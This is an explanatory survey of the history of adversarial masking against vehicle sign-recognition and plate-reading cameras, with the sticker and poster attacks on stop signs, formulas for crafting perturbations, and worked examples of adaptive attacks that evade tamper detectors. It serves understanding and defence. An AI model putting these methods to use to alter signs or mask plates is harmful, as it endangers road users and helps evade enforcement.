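# The arms race between adversarial masking and its detection in road-safety vision systems

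## How machines read the road, and what it means to fool them

Many modern cars read road signs with a camera behind the windscreen. Police forces and road authorities read number plates with cameras on poles, gantries and patrol cars. Both kinds of system interpret their images with software, now usually a neural network, which has learned from labelled examples which patterns of pixels go with which sign or character. Adversarial masking is a physical change, such as a sticker, a covering or a beam of light, intended to make the machine miss or misread a sign, a vehicle or a plate. Tamper detection means trying to tell whether someone has manipulated an object or its image, which is a separate task from reading it.

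Sign recognition, which uses a camera and software to find road signs and work out their meaning, reached production cars in 2008 and is now common. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found it in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States, based on the brands' websites and manuals.

### One sign, from camera to dashboard

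When a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a round sign with the number 30, its camera delivers a stream of still images, or frames, in which the sign starts as a smudge a few pixels wide and grows. If the camera can make out the sign from 50 metres and takes 30 frames a second, the software has about 3.6 seconds, or a little over a hundred frames, to identify it.

In each frame, a detector searches for anything that looks like a sign and draws a box around it. A classifier then scores the contents of the box for every sign type it has learned (30 limit, 50 limit, stop, no overtaking) and picks the type with the highest score, provided that score is above a threshold. One-stage detectors, of which YOLO is the best known, combine these steps in a single, fast pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions of the image and then label them, which takes longer but tends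 to be more accurate.

Single frames are unreliable, so the software combines them. Tracking links the boxes in successive frames to one physical sign, so the labels from other frames can override one that appears only once. According to Wang and colleagues, tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but many commercial systems also have a spatial memory, which keeps a detected sign until the car has passed it.

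The car then uses satellite navigation to find its position and looks up the speed limit stored in its map for that stretch of road. The map and the camera often give different limits. A lorry may have hidden the sign, roadworks may have brought a temporary limit, or the map may be out of date. The explainer *Intelligent Speed Assistance* adds that the vehicle also has to work out whether a sign applies to its lane, its vehicle class and the time of day.

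A mistake at this stage looks to the driver exactly like a misread sign. In July 2026 the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove a Tesla for about 400 km with its FSD system switched on. As Claims Journal reported in *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the screen showed that the car had recognised the 30 km/h signs, yet it often gave the limit as 50. This was a short test by an advocacy group, but the pattern points to an error after the camera had read the sign correctly, perhaps in the map or in the rule for weighing the map against the sign.

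The result then goes to the dashboard or the controls. *Vehicle Assistance* (2026), a test protocol from Euro NCAP, the European body that gives cars safety ratings, defines speed limiters and cruise controls that take their set speed from the recognised limit "with or without driver confirmation". Without confirmation, a car that misreads a sign can adopt the wrong speed before anyone has looked at the sign.

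### Driver assistance, automated driving and the European rule

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5, at which the car does all the driving without human intervention (Gupta and Passerone, 2026, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*). Up to Level 2, the system may steer, brake and hold a speed, but it only assists the driver, who has to watch the road throughout. Tesla's FSD (Full Self-Driving) is in this group despite its name. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW calls it a driver assistance system in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The distinction matters for masking because a driver who is watching the road can still read a sign that fools the system, whereas in a fully automated car nobody has that task.

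The European Union requires new vehicles to have intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the current speed limit and reacts when the car exceeds it. The detailed requirements, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), have applied since 6 July 2022, at first to newly approved vehicle types. Every new vehicle registered in the EU since 7 July 2024 has needed such a system, according to the law firm Noerr's *Advanced vehicle systems* (2024).

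Every system must display the limit and either warn a speeding driver or try to hold the car to the limit. It must recognise a numerical sign no later than two seconds after passing it. In a drive on public roads, it must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types. Drivers can override the speed control with the accelerator or switch the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. Manufacturers that rely on maps must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years.

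The approval test covers only signs in good condition. It excludes signs that are significantly faded, bent, cracked or vandalised, signs behind leaves, snow or dirt, and driving in blinding direct sunlight, fog or heavy rain. A system can therefore pass without being tested on a tampered sign. The omission was deliberate. In the regulation's preamble, the European Commission mentions "missing, vandalised, manipulated or otherwise damaged signs" and concludes that the driver must always remain responsible. The same preamble gives a numerical sign at the roadside precedence over any other information in the vehicle. This is sensible at roadworks, where the map is usually wrong, but a system built that way will also follow a convincing fake sign over a correct map.

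### Plate readers and speed cameras

A plate reader does a similar job from the roadside. Its camera photographs passing vehicles, often with an infrared lamp, since plates reflect light back towards its source. Software finds the plate, reads the characters and compares them with a list, for instance of stolen or uninsured vehicles. Some speed cameras measure a vehicle's speed at one point with radar, a laser or sensors in the road, then use the plate to identify the owner. Others record the plate at two places a known distance apart and calculate the average speed, so they get no measurement if the plate goes unread at either place.

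The motives differ too. Someone who alters a sign fools another person's car, while a driver who masks a plate is usually trying to avoid a fine, a toll or the police.

### Three ways to be wrong

A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, such as a speed-limit sign at the roadside. An appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there, such as a stop sign on an empty stretch of road. In a misreading attack, the system detects the sign but gets its meaning wrong, for example by reading a limit of 30 as 80. With a plate reader, a hiding attack keeps the plate out of the record, and a misreading attack puts in a wrong number, which may belong to another motorist.

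A car that misses a stop sign can drive into a junction without stopping, and one that detects a sign that isn't there can brake hard in front of following traffic. Researchers have mostly produced these effects with a patch, a printed sticker or poster whose pattern they compute to mislead a vision model. They report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. A trial may be a single frame or a complete drive past the sign, and the two can give very different success rates.

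### How small changes add up

A program that reads thousands of clean signs correctly can fail because of a change that a person barely notices. A model much simpler than a neural network shows how this can happen.

Suppose a program looks at grey images of 100 by 100 pixels and has to choose between "30" and "80". Each of the 10,000 pixels has a brightness x between 0 (black) and 255 (white). The program multiplies every brightness by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

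score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

A positive score means "30" and a negative score means "80". In this example, every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and a clean picture of a 30 sign scores +12.

An attacker can darken every pixel that has a positive weight by 2 brightness steps and brighten every pixel that has a negative weight by 2, changing no pixel by more than 1% of the brightness range. Each change lowers the score by only 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 20, from +12 to −8, so the program outputs "80".

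Random changes of the same size have very little effect. If each pixel goes up or down by 2 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.002 × √10,000 = 0.2, a hundredth as much. A classifier can therefore work well on grainy images and still be fooled by someone who knows which way to change each pixel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that the score shifts by ε × m × n, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. The more pixels there are, the less each one needs to change. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change needed to turn a score into its exact negative. Every pixel has to move by twice the score divided by the sum of the weights' sizes. Here the score is 12 and the sum is 10, so each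 pixel moves by 2 × 12 / 10, or 2.4 steps.

Nobody at the roadside can adjust every pixel in a passing car's camera, but a sticker can change a small share of them by a lot. In the example, moving 500 pixels (5% of the image) 40 steps each in the harmful direction also lowers the score by 20. A real sticker must also work from many distances and angles and in changing light.

The effect is just as strong in a real linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and altering the images raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were as large as a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits. A deep network mislabeled a photograph after a much smaller change, about the size of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

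It is less clear whether deep networks fail for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they do, because a network behaves almost like a linear model close to any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks behaved less linearly in the direction of an attack than in random directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that networks fail because they store more features than they have neurons, which makes the features interfere with one another. It also concedes that no explanation has won wide acceptance. The arithmetic above, though exact for the toy model, is therefore only suggestive for the network in a car, and defenders have no agreed cause to remove.

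### What the attacker knows

The attacker in the example needed to know the sign of every weight. Researchers call this the white-box setting, where the attacker can see the model's inner workings and calculate the most damaging change. In a black-box setting, the attacker can see only the model's outputs, or nothing at all.

Carmakers do not publish their sign-recognition software, and Wang and colleagues know of no general way to reverse-engineer it. The practical route is transfer, in which an attacker builds the attack on a model they have and uses it on another. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses, but the attack becomes less effective. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit-reading network directly, it misread 89.4% of the altered images. It misread 40.9% when the images were built on a second network, trained differently. Results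 from direct, or white-box, attacks are therefore best read as the most an attacker could hope for against a car.

### How often sign reading fails with no attacker

Sign recognition makes many mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles and scored their speed-limit displays in two ways. The first was the share of distance driven with the correct limit on display, which is how the EU test scores them. The second was the share of limit changes that the car got right. Auto Express published the figures in *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

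| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The gap arises because a long road with one constant limit adds a lot to the score by distance but little to the score by limit changes. The second score is more relevant here, since each change requires the system to take in something new. A 2024 draft of Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Assistance* set a threshold of more than 80% on both, which the MG would have missed. Thatcham had already disregarded delays of up to two seconds, as Autocar noted in *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, so delays of that length do not explain the errors.

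The cars repeatedly displayed speed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 and 100 mph. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that the Tesla had trouble with LED signs and in the countryside, where its map data was poorer.

The published results do not show how many errors come from dirt, glare, damage or stale maps, but carmakers do list the causes. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page of its owner's manual, lists dirty signs, rain, snow, fog, shadows, objects in front of the sign, non-standard lettering and signs attached to other vehicles. Systems can also fail when the sign is in perfect condition. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that in a 100-day trial of Tesla's FSD, drivers had to step in more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits such as school zones. On one occasion, the car obeyed a school-zone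 limit in the evening, when it did not apply.

A wrong reading is therefore very weak evidence of tampering. Suppose vandals had altered one sign in 10,000 and every alteration fooled the car. Over 10,000 limit changes, a car as good as the BMW would get about 970 wrong for ordinary reasons and one because of the vandals. A tamper detector has to find some trace of the manipulation itself, without raising an alarm at every muddy, sun-bleached or half-hidden sign.

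## 2013 to 2018: the first altered stop signs and the dispute over whether they mattered

In the first images that researchers manipulated to fool a neural network, people could see no trace of the manipulation at all. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it output a wrong label of their choice. If x is the image, r the change, f the classifier and l the wrong label, they wanted

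the smallest r for which f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel staying inside the normal brightness range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they settled for an approximation, and it worked on every network and every image they tried. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked just like the originals. The name the group gave such images, adversarial examples, has stuck.

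Random noise was again far less harmful than computed changes. A classifier still identified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The altered digits also fooled other networks to some extent. Examples built on one network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with half as many neurons in each inner layer, where somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. Examples built on the smaller network caused an error rate of only 6.6% in the larger one.

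### Why a printed attack is harder

These attacks changed an image file and fed it straight to the network. Someone with a sticker can change only the sign, and the car's camera takes its own picture. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested how much of the effect survives being photographed. They printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone pointed roughly straight at them in ordinary indoor light, and gave the new photos to the classifier.

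A crude attack, which changed pixel brightness by up to 16 of 255 steps in a single calculation, held up well when the altered images were printed and photographed. The classifier was right on 36% of the photographed altered images, compared with 80% of the photographed clean ones. A more refined attack cut accuracy to 1% on the computer, but accuracy returned to 60% after the images were printed and photographed, because the camera lost the finer adjustments the attack relied on.

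The toy classifier from the previous section, whose attacker nudged each pixel separately, helps explain this. If the camera moves back until four of the old pixels fall on one new pixel, the new pixel records their average, and many of the nudges cancel. A change of angle also shifts the pattern, so nudges land on pixels where they do no harm or even help the classifier. Printers add further errors because they cannot reproduce every colour.

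When Kurakin and colleagues simulated changes in lighting by adjusting only brightness and contrast, fewer than 5% of the images from their two simpler attacks lost their effect. Blur, noise and image compression were much more disruptive, undoing up to 80 or 90% of the subtler attacks. Real light can be less uniform than these adjustments, since shade can fall across half a sign.

An attacker can compensate by making the change bigger, but that makes it easier for people to notice. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, still say that physical attacks usually require much larger changes.

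### "No need to worry"

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's movement would solve the problem of altered signs. A car's camera records a sign from a continuous range of distances and angles. If an altered sign fools the detector only within a narrow part of that range, the detector will still be right in most frames, and a majority vote over recent frames will find the stop sign. They supported this with a drive and photographs of printed signs.

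The researchers altered 100 pictures of stop signs to fool the one-stage detector YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered with one of the stronger methods. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. For a driving test, they fixed a webcam to a car's windscreen and drove towards a few printed signs, which were smaller than real ones. YOLO made few mistakes, though it identified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames.

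The photographs are weaker evidence than they look, because at 1.5 metres the detector already missed 72% of the clean signs, which left little room for an attack to show any effect. But signs altered to fool a separate sign classifier had coarser patterns, and one set of these reduced YOLO's detection rate more at the longer distance, where it found 7% of them compared with 30% of the clean versions. Lu and colleagues thought this was because the coarser pattern was easier to see from afar. There were only 30 such signs, but they suggested that coarser patterns might make an attack more robust.

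The group conceded that its method of attacking the detector was not ideal and that it had done only a simple test of viewing angle. It also asked whether anyone could build an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions. If nobody could, such examples might turn out to be a curiosity.

### Averaging over many views

The following week, Athalye (2017) responded in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website, agreeing that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging one doctored picture of a cat by 0.2% was enough to make the classifier label it a cat again. Athalye addressed this by including enlargement and other changes of view in the calculation of the attack.

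Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called the method expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack looks for an altered image x′ that makes the wrong label ŷ as probable as possible in one fixed view. Theirs looks for the x′ that maximises

E<sub>t∼T</sub> [ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ], with no pixel changed by more than ε.

Here t is one way of viewing the image, such as a particular zoom, rotation and brightness, and t(x′) is the altered image seen that way. T is the range of views the attacker wants to cover. P is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label, and E is the average over views drawn at random from T. A pixel change that helps the attack in one view and hurts it in another adds little to this average, so the search favours changes that help in most views.

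In their main comparison, the researchers tried to make the cat pass for an oil filter at every magnification from one to five times. An ordinary attack worked only at the original size. Optimising for five fixed magnifications produced an image that worked at those five but failed in between, while optimising for randomly sampled magnifications worked across the whole range. Printed copies still fooled the classifier when a phone camera moved around them. For the final version of the paper, the researchers 3D-printed a turtle that a standard classifier mistook for a rifle from many angles and in very different lighting.

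The formula offers no guarantee for views outside T, and a wider T generally requires a larger change to the object. The demonstrations did not answer part of the Illinois argument, because they fooled classifiers, which label a whole picture, and involved no road signs.

### The sticker attack on stop signs

The study that made altered stop signs famous, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), appeared later that July. It introduced a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. Like expectation over transformation, RP2 looks for one change that works across many views. Some of those views are real photographs of the sign, because simulated ones can miss physical effects. RP2 also confines the change to the sign itself, allows for printing errors and can shape the result to look like graffiti, which drivers are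 used to ignoring.

The team attacked two sign classifiers it had built. LISA-CNN, trained on 17 kinds of American sign, classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on a German collection with American stop signs swapped in for the German ones, scored 95.7%. The goal of the white-box attack was to make the classifiers label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, 45 for the first and 80 for the second.

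In the stationary tests, the team photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees off centre. A picture counted as a success only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same position. For the moving tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car and filmed from about 76 metres away until the car had passed the sign. The car travelled on a straight road at no more than 20 mph, and the team classified every tenth frame.

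| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size printed poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The figures for the moving car bear directly on the majority-vote argument, because if more than four-fifths of the frames give the same wrong answer, a vote makes the error more certain.

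Each stationary percentage is based on 15 pictures, so 80% means 12 pictures. Some of the misclassifications were also narrow. From 1.5 metres away and 45 degrees off centre, LISA-CNN gave the abstract-sticker sign a 37% probability of being a 45 speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. A system that ignores low scores, as many do, might have reported nothing for that picture. From straight ahead and farther away, the classifier usually gave the wrong answer a much higher probability.

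More importantly, unlike a car's vision system, these classifiers did not have to find the sign, because the researchers cropped every image by hand first. When they repeated the sticker test with looser, partly random crops, the share of images classified as the intended speed limit fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. Even so, LISA-CNN misclassified the stop sign in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 100%.

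The team did not test RP2 in a black-box setting. It reasoned that an attacker could get a close copy of a car's model by reverse-engineering the vehicle, though seven years later Wang and colleagues knew of no general way to do so. The experiment used no tracking or map, and the car only carried the phone. Tests on production cars came later.

### Could anyone fool a detector?

The Illinois group based its next argument on the hand-cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's own pictures and videos. Both found every altered sign in the published pictures. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

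Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why detectors might be harder to fool than classifiers. Cropping a sign tightly and scaling it to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and slant, which were supposed to break the attack. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to overcome. A detector has to draw its own box and does so imprecisely, so the pattern lands in a slightly different place each time. It can also use the sign's surroundings. The group claimed only that nobody had yet shown that detectors could be fooled, not that they were immune.

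By December the same researchers had fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), they averaged over frames from videos of approaches to real stop signs and produced three patterns that reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when pasted into other videos. Printed on paper, two of the three worked only occasionally. The third worked better, and it altered the sign drastically. In the recorded drive-by where it succeeded, the sign stood against a tree, and the poor contrast may have helped.

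*ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN with printed stop signs that had undisguised alterations. A person would probably notice something odd about such a sign but still read it as a stop sign.

The RP2 team then adapted its method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). They built a hiding attack on YOLO v2 and ran the same kind of video through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attack transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign.

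| Alteration and place | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

This showed that a printed object could fool a detector in most frames, outdoors as well as indoors, if the attacker knew the model. Outdoors, both versions failed to fool an unfamiliar model in most frames, so a majority vote across frames would have protected the car. The team also made a first "appearing" attack, in which YOLO v2 reported stickers on a wall and a cupboard as stop signs in 25 to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

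The recordings of the hiding attack began only 9 metres from the sign. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about two-thirds of a second and could not stop within it even by braking hard, so it would have to recognise the sign much earlier. The experiment therefore leaves out most of the approach that matters to a driver. Eykholt and colleagues found that poor light, long distances and sharp angles could obscure the details the attack depended on. They left open whether the attack would defeat a complete driving system.

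### A bag over the sign

Other researchers thought the contest had moved away from real threats. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Signs also blow over in storms, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. A self-driving car has to handle all these cases safely, and one that can also has some protection against attacks that hide signs.

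This argument is strong for safety at junctions, but it applies less well to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Drivers and road crews can see that a sign has a bag over it, but they may ignore a bit of graffiti for months because people can still read the sign. Planning for missing signs also doesn't help much when the car misreads a sign as something else, such as a higher speed limit. How much these differences matter depends on whether the stickers work on real cars, and in 2018 nobody had published good evidence either way.

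### The 2024 re-test

LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN became the standard targets for research on sign attacks, and researchers were still testing new methods on them in 2024. That December, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, asked whether the choice of target had shaped the results. They trained both designs, a third made for signs and five general-purpose image classifiers on both the American and the German collections. All eight scored above 96% on clean images.

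They then attacked each network with its own altered images on a computer. Under the inconspicuous attack on the American stop sign, LISA-CNN classified the sign as a 45 speed limit with 95% confidence, and GTSRB-CNN did so with 80%. Three of the general-purpose networks also misclassified it, but with only 31 to 47% confidence. Both this attack and a more visible one failed against the other two, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2. Size does not explain the difference, since GTSRB-CNN was the largest of the eight networks and LISA-CNN the smallest.

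The researchers tested only the three sign-specific designs on printed signs, which they pinned to a white wall and filmed with an approaching camera. The attack success rates ranged from 0 to 100%. LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, misclassified the altered stop sign every time. The same design trained on the German collection misclassified the inconspicuous version in 1.7% of cases and the visible one in 39%. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that networks trained on the American collection are easier to fool because it is smaller.

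RP2 achieved its 84.8% success rate from a moving car against what now looks like an unusually easy target. The 87.5% for GTSRB-CNN is harder to interpret. In the re-test, that design, trained on German data, misread the printed signs in fewer than 5% of cases. But the re-test used its own attack, which relied on simulated views alone, whereas RP2 had also used real photographs, so it did not directly repeat the 2017 experiment. Both early results show that a few stickers can defeat a particular classifier from many positions, but they are a poor guide to how often stickers would defeat a different one. The re-test does not affect the YOLO v2 results, which do not depend on either classifier.

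## 2004 to 2022: why the two sides escalate, and how the first tamper detectors fell

One defence against altered images that can fool a classifier is a second program that detects the alteration and raises an alarm. Researchers published many such tamper detectors from 2016 onwards, and other researchers soon evaded nearly all of those they examined. Spammers and spam-filter makers had gone through the same cycle more than a decade earlier, and their experience led to an early mathematical model of the contest.

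### The spam game

Early spam filters learned which words are typical of junk mail. Spammers added harmless words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation, and when filter makers caught up, spammers moved on to new tricks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes a later round that began in 2005, when spammers started sending their text as images, which word filters could not read. Filter makers blocked images they had seen before and added software that reads text in images. Spammers then added random noise to their images to defeat that software, much as websites distort letters to block bots. Filter makers next built filters that judged an image's general appearance. Image spam declined, but spammers kept finding other ways around the filters.

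Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled such contests as a game with costs and gains on both sides. Their filter was a weighted sum, like the toy classifier that told a 30 sign from an 80. Every word raised or lowered a message's spam score, and the filter blocked messages above a threshold. The spammer knew the weights, gained a fixed amount for each message that got through and paid for each change. Such a spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the score below the threshold, and makes them only if

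cost of the changes < gain from getting the message through.

In one experiment, a spammer gained 20 points for getting a message through and lost 1 for each word added, so the spammer could add about 20 words before losing points overall. The test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer added words and all 481 afterward.

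The team then built a filter to account for the padding. For each incoming message, it worked out which spam messages the spammer could have altered to produce it, and counted their probability as evidence of spam. It missed only 93 messages and blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the ordinary filter had wrongly blocked two. In both cases the side that moved last won, and the rules of the experiment partly explain the new filter's success. It had exact information about the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer chose words assuming the old filter was still running.

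When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Once the padding words became common in spam, the filter treated them as suspicious, so the spammer switched to others. After a round without the old words in spam, the filter treated them as harmless again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels from one round to the next.

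The anticipating filter missed 93 spam messages when blocking a legitimate email counted as 10 times as bad as letting spam through. At 1,000 times as bad, it had to be more cautious about false alarms and missed 164. A tamper detector for road signs faces the same trade-off, since nearly all the signs it checks are genuine.

### Reacting and anticipating

A filter maker who blocks each new trick only after it appears is defending reactively. The attacker studies the system and finds a way past it, the designer studies the attack and updates the system, and the attacker starts again. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that this leaves the system open to the next attack. Biggio and Roli recommend a proactive approach, in which the designer simulates likely attacks before release and fixes the weaknesses they expose.

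Anticipating attacks is not always better than reacting to them, though. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proved a limit on how much worse a reactive defender can do than the best fixed proactive defence, even against an attacker who knows the defender's strategy. The defender has to learn from the whole history of attacks and not overreact to the latest one. The oscillating spam filter did not meet this condition because it learned each time from only the latest round of messages.

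Defenders benefit most from reacting when the attacker has to choose a method first. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, any attack method that ignores the defender's model produces images with their own statistical pattern, so a defender can collect samples and train on them. If the attacker can study the detector and design images to evade it, the defender has no fixed pattern to learn.

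Carmakers may struggle to collect samples of attacks. A spam filter's users supply a steady flow of new spam, but a car that misreads an altered sign may record nothing unusual, and the first sample may come from a crash. Carmakers also move first, because their cars are on the road with the software installed before anyone attacks them.

### Why it pays to move second

An example with invented numbers shows how much the order of moves can matter. Suppose a driver gains 100 by passing a toll camera with a masked number plate. The driver can choose between two kinds of masking, A and B, which cost 10 each. The road operator can run only one of two detectors at a time. Detector 1 catches A 90% of the time and B 20%, and Detector 2 has the opposite rates. The driver's average payoff is 100 times the chance of getting through, minus 10.

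| | Masking A | Masking B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0 | 70 |
| Detector 2 | 70 | 0 |

If the operator announces detector 1 and cannot change it, the driver picks B and gains 70. Announcing detector 2 is no better, because the driver then picks A. But if the driver has to commit first, say by fitting a covering that is hard to remove, the operator runs the matching detector and the driver gains nothing.

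Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees that move before responding. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) describes a machine learning version that Brückner and Scheffer introduced in 2011. The designer of a model moves first, and the attacker then alters the data to minimize the attacker's own loss. A sensible designer therefore chooses the model that will perform best on the altered data, which may not be the one that performs best on the original data.

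### What stops the escalation

Escalation stops when the attacker's next move would cost more than it gains. In the toll example, the driver gives up if the better masking costs more than 80, because it gets through 80% of the time and so saves 80 on average. But attacks tend to become cheaper once somebody packages them for others to use. Biggio and Roli give the example of phishing kits, which let people without technical skill break into vulnerable websites and hide fraudulent pages there.

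The operator could also keep the choice of detector secret. The driver would then have to guess, but could try A on one trip and B on another and see which leads to a bill. In spam filtering, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* gave efficient methods for learning enough about a hidden weighted-sum filter to get past it. Secrecy therefore delays an attacker who can keep testing, and is worth more when each test is expensive or risky.

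Randomisation is more durable. If the operator picks a detector by coin toss for every passing car, either kind of masking gets through 45% of the time, and the driver's payoff falls from 70 to 35. The driver gains nothing by learning the rule, since there is no pattern to exploit. This holds only if no third kind of masking gets past both detectors.

Fining those who are caught adds deterrence. Against a single announced detector, the driver picks the masking that it catches only 20% of the time, so the fine has to exceed 350 to make the attempt a loss (70 − 0.2 × 350 = 0). With the coin toss, the driver is caught 55% of the time, and a fine of about 64 is enough. The model of Dalvi and colleagues also allows for a loss when the filter catches the attacker, although they set it to zero in their spam experiments. On the road, a fine works only if the police can find the offender, which is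 difficult when the masked plate would have identified the car, or when someone altered a sign days earlier and left.

### What an adaptive attack changes

An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. In the toll example, the driver makes an adaptive attack by choosing B after the operator announces detector 1. With neural networks, the attacker has far more than two options and finds the best one by calculation.

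Take an attacker who wants a classifier to give the wrong label for an image x. An ordinary attack looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c × L(x′).

The first term measures the size of the change. L is a penalty that stays high until the classifier gives the wrong label, and c sets how much weight the penalty gets. Nothing in this formula refers to a detector, so the result may well carry traces that a detector can find. An adaptive attack adds a second penalty, D, which is high while the detector's suspicion score is above its alarm threshold and zero below it:

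‖x′ − x‖² + c × [L(x′) + D(x′)].

The attacker now searches for images that fool both the classifier and the detector. In the earlier attack on the toy sign classifier, moving each of the 10,000 pixels by 2 brightness steps lowered the score by 0.002 per pixel, from +12 to −8. Suppose a detector computes a second weighted sum of the pixels and raises an alarm if that sum is more than 5 away from its usual value. Its weights are the same size as the classifier's, with the same sign at 7,500 pixels and the opposite sign at the other 2,500. The original attack shifts the detector's sum by 0.002 × (7,500 − 2,500) = 10, which sets off the alarm.

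An adaptive attacker changes only 5,000 pixels, half from each group, but has to move each by 3 steps, where 2 were enough before. The classifier's score falls by 5,000 × 0.003 = 15, from +12 to −3, so it outputs "80". The detector raises no alarm because the two groups cancel exactly in its sum. Because the attacker can adjust thousands of pixels and has only two conditions to meet, many such solutions exist.

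Neural networks are not simple sums, so whether this works against a real detector is a matter for experiment.

### 2017: ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Each detector faced attackers who knew nothing about it, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew its design but not the trained detector itself.

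When the researchers used a stronger attack, even one not designed to evade the detector, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported. Attackers with full knowledge got past all ten.

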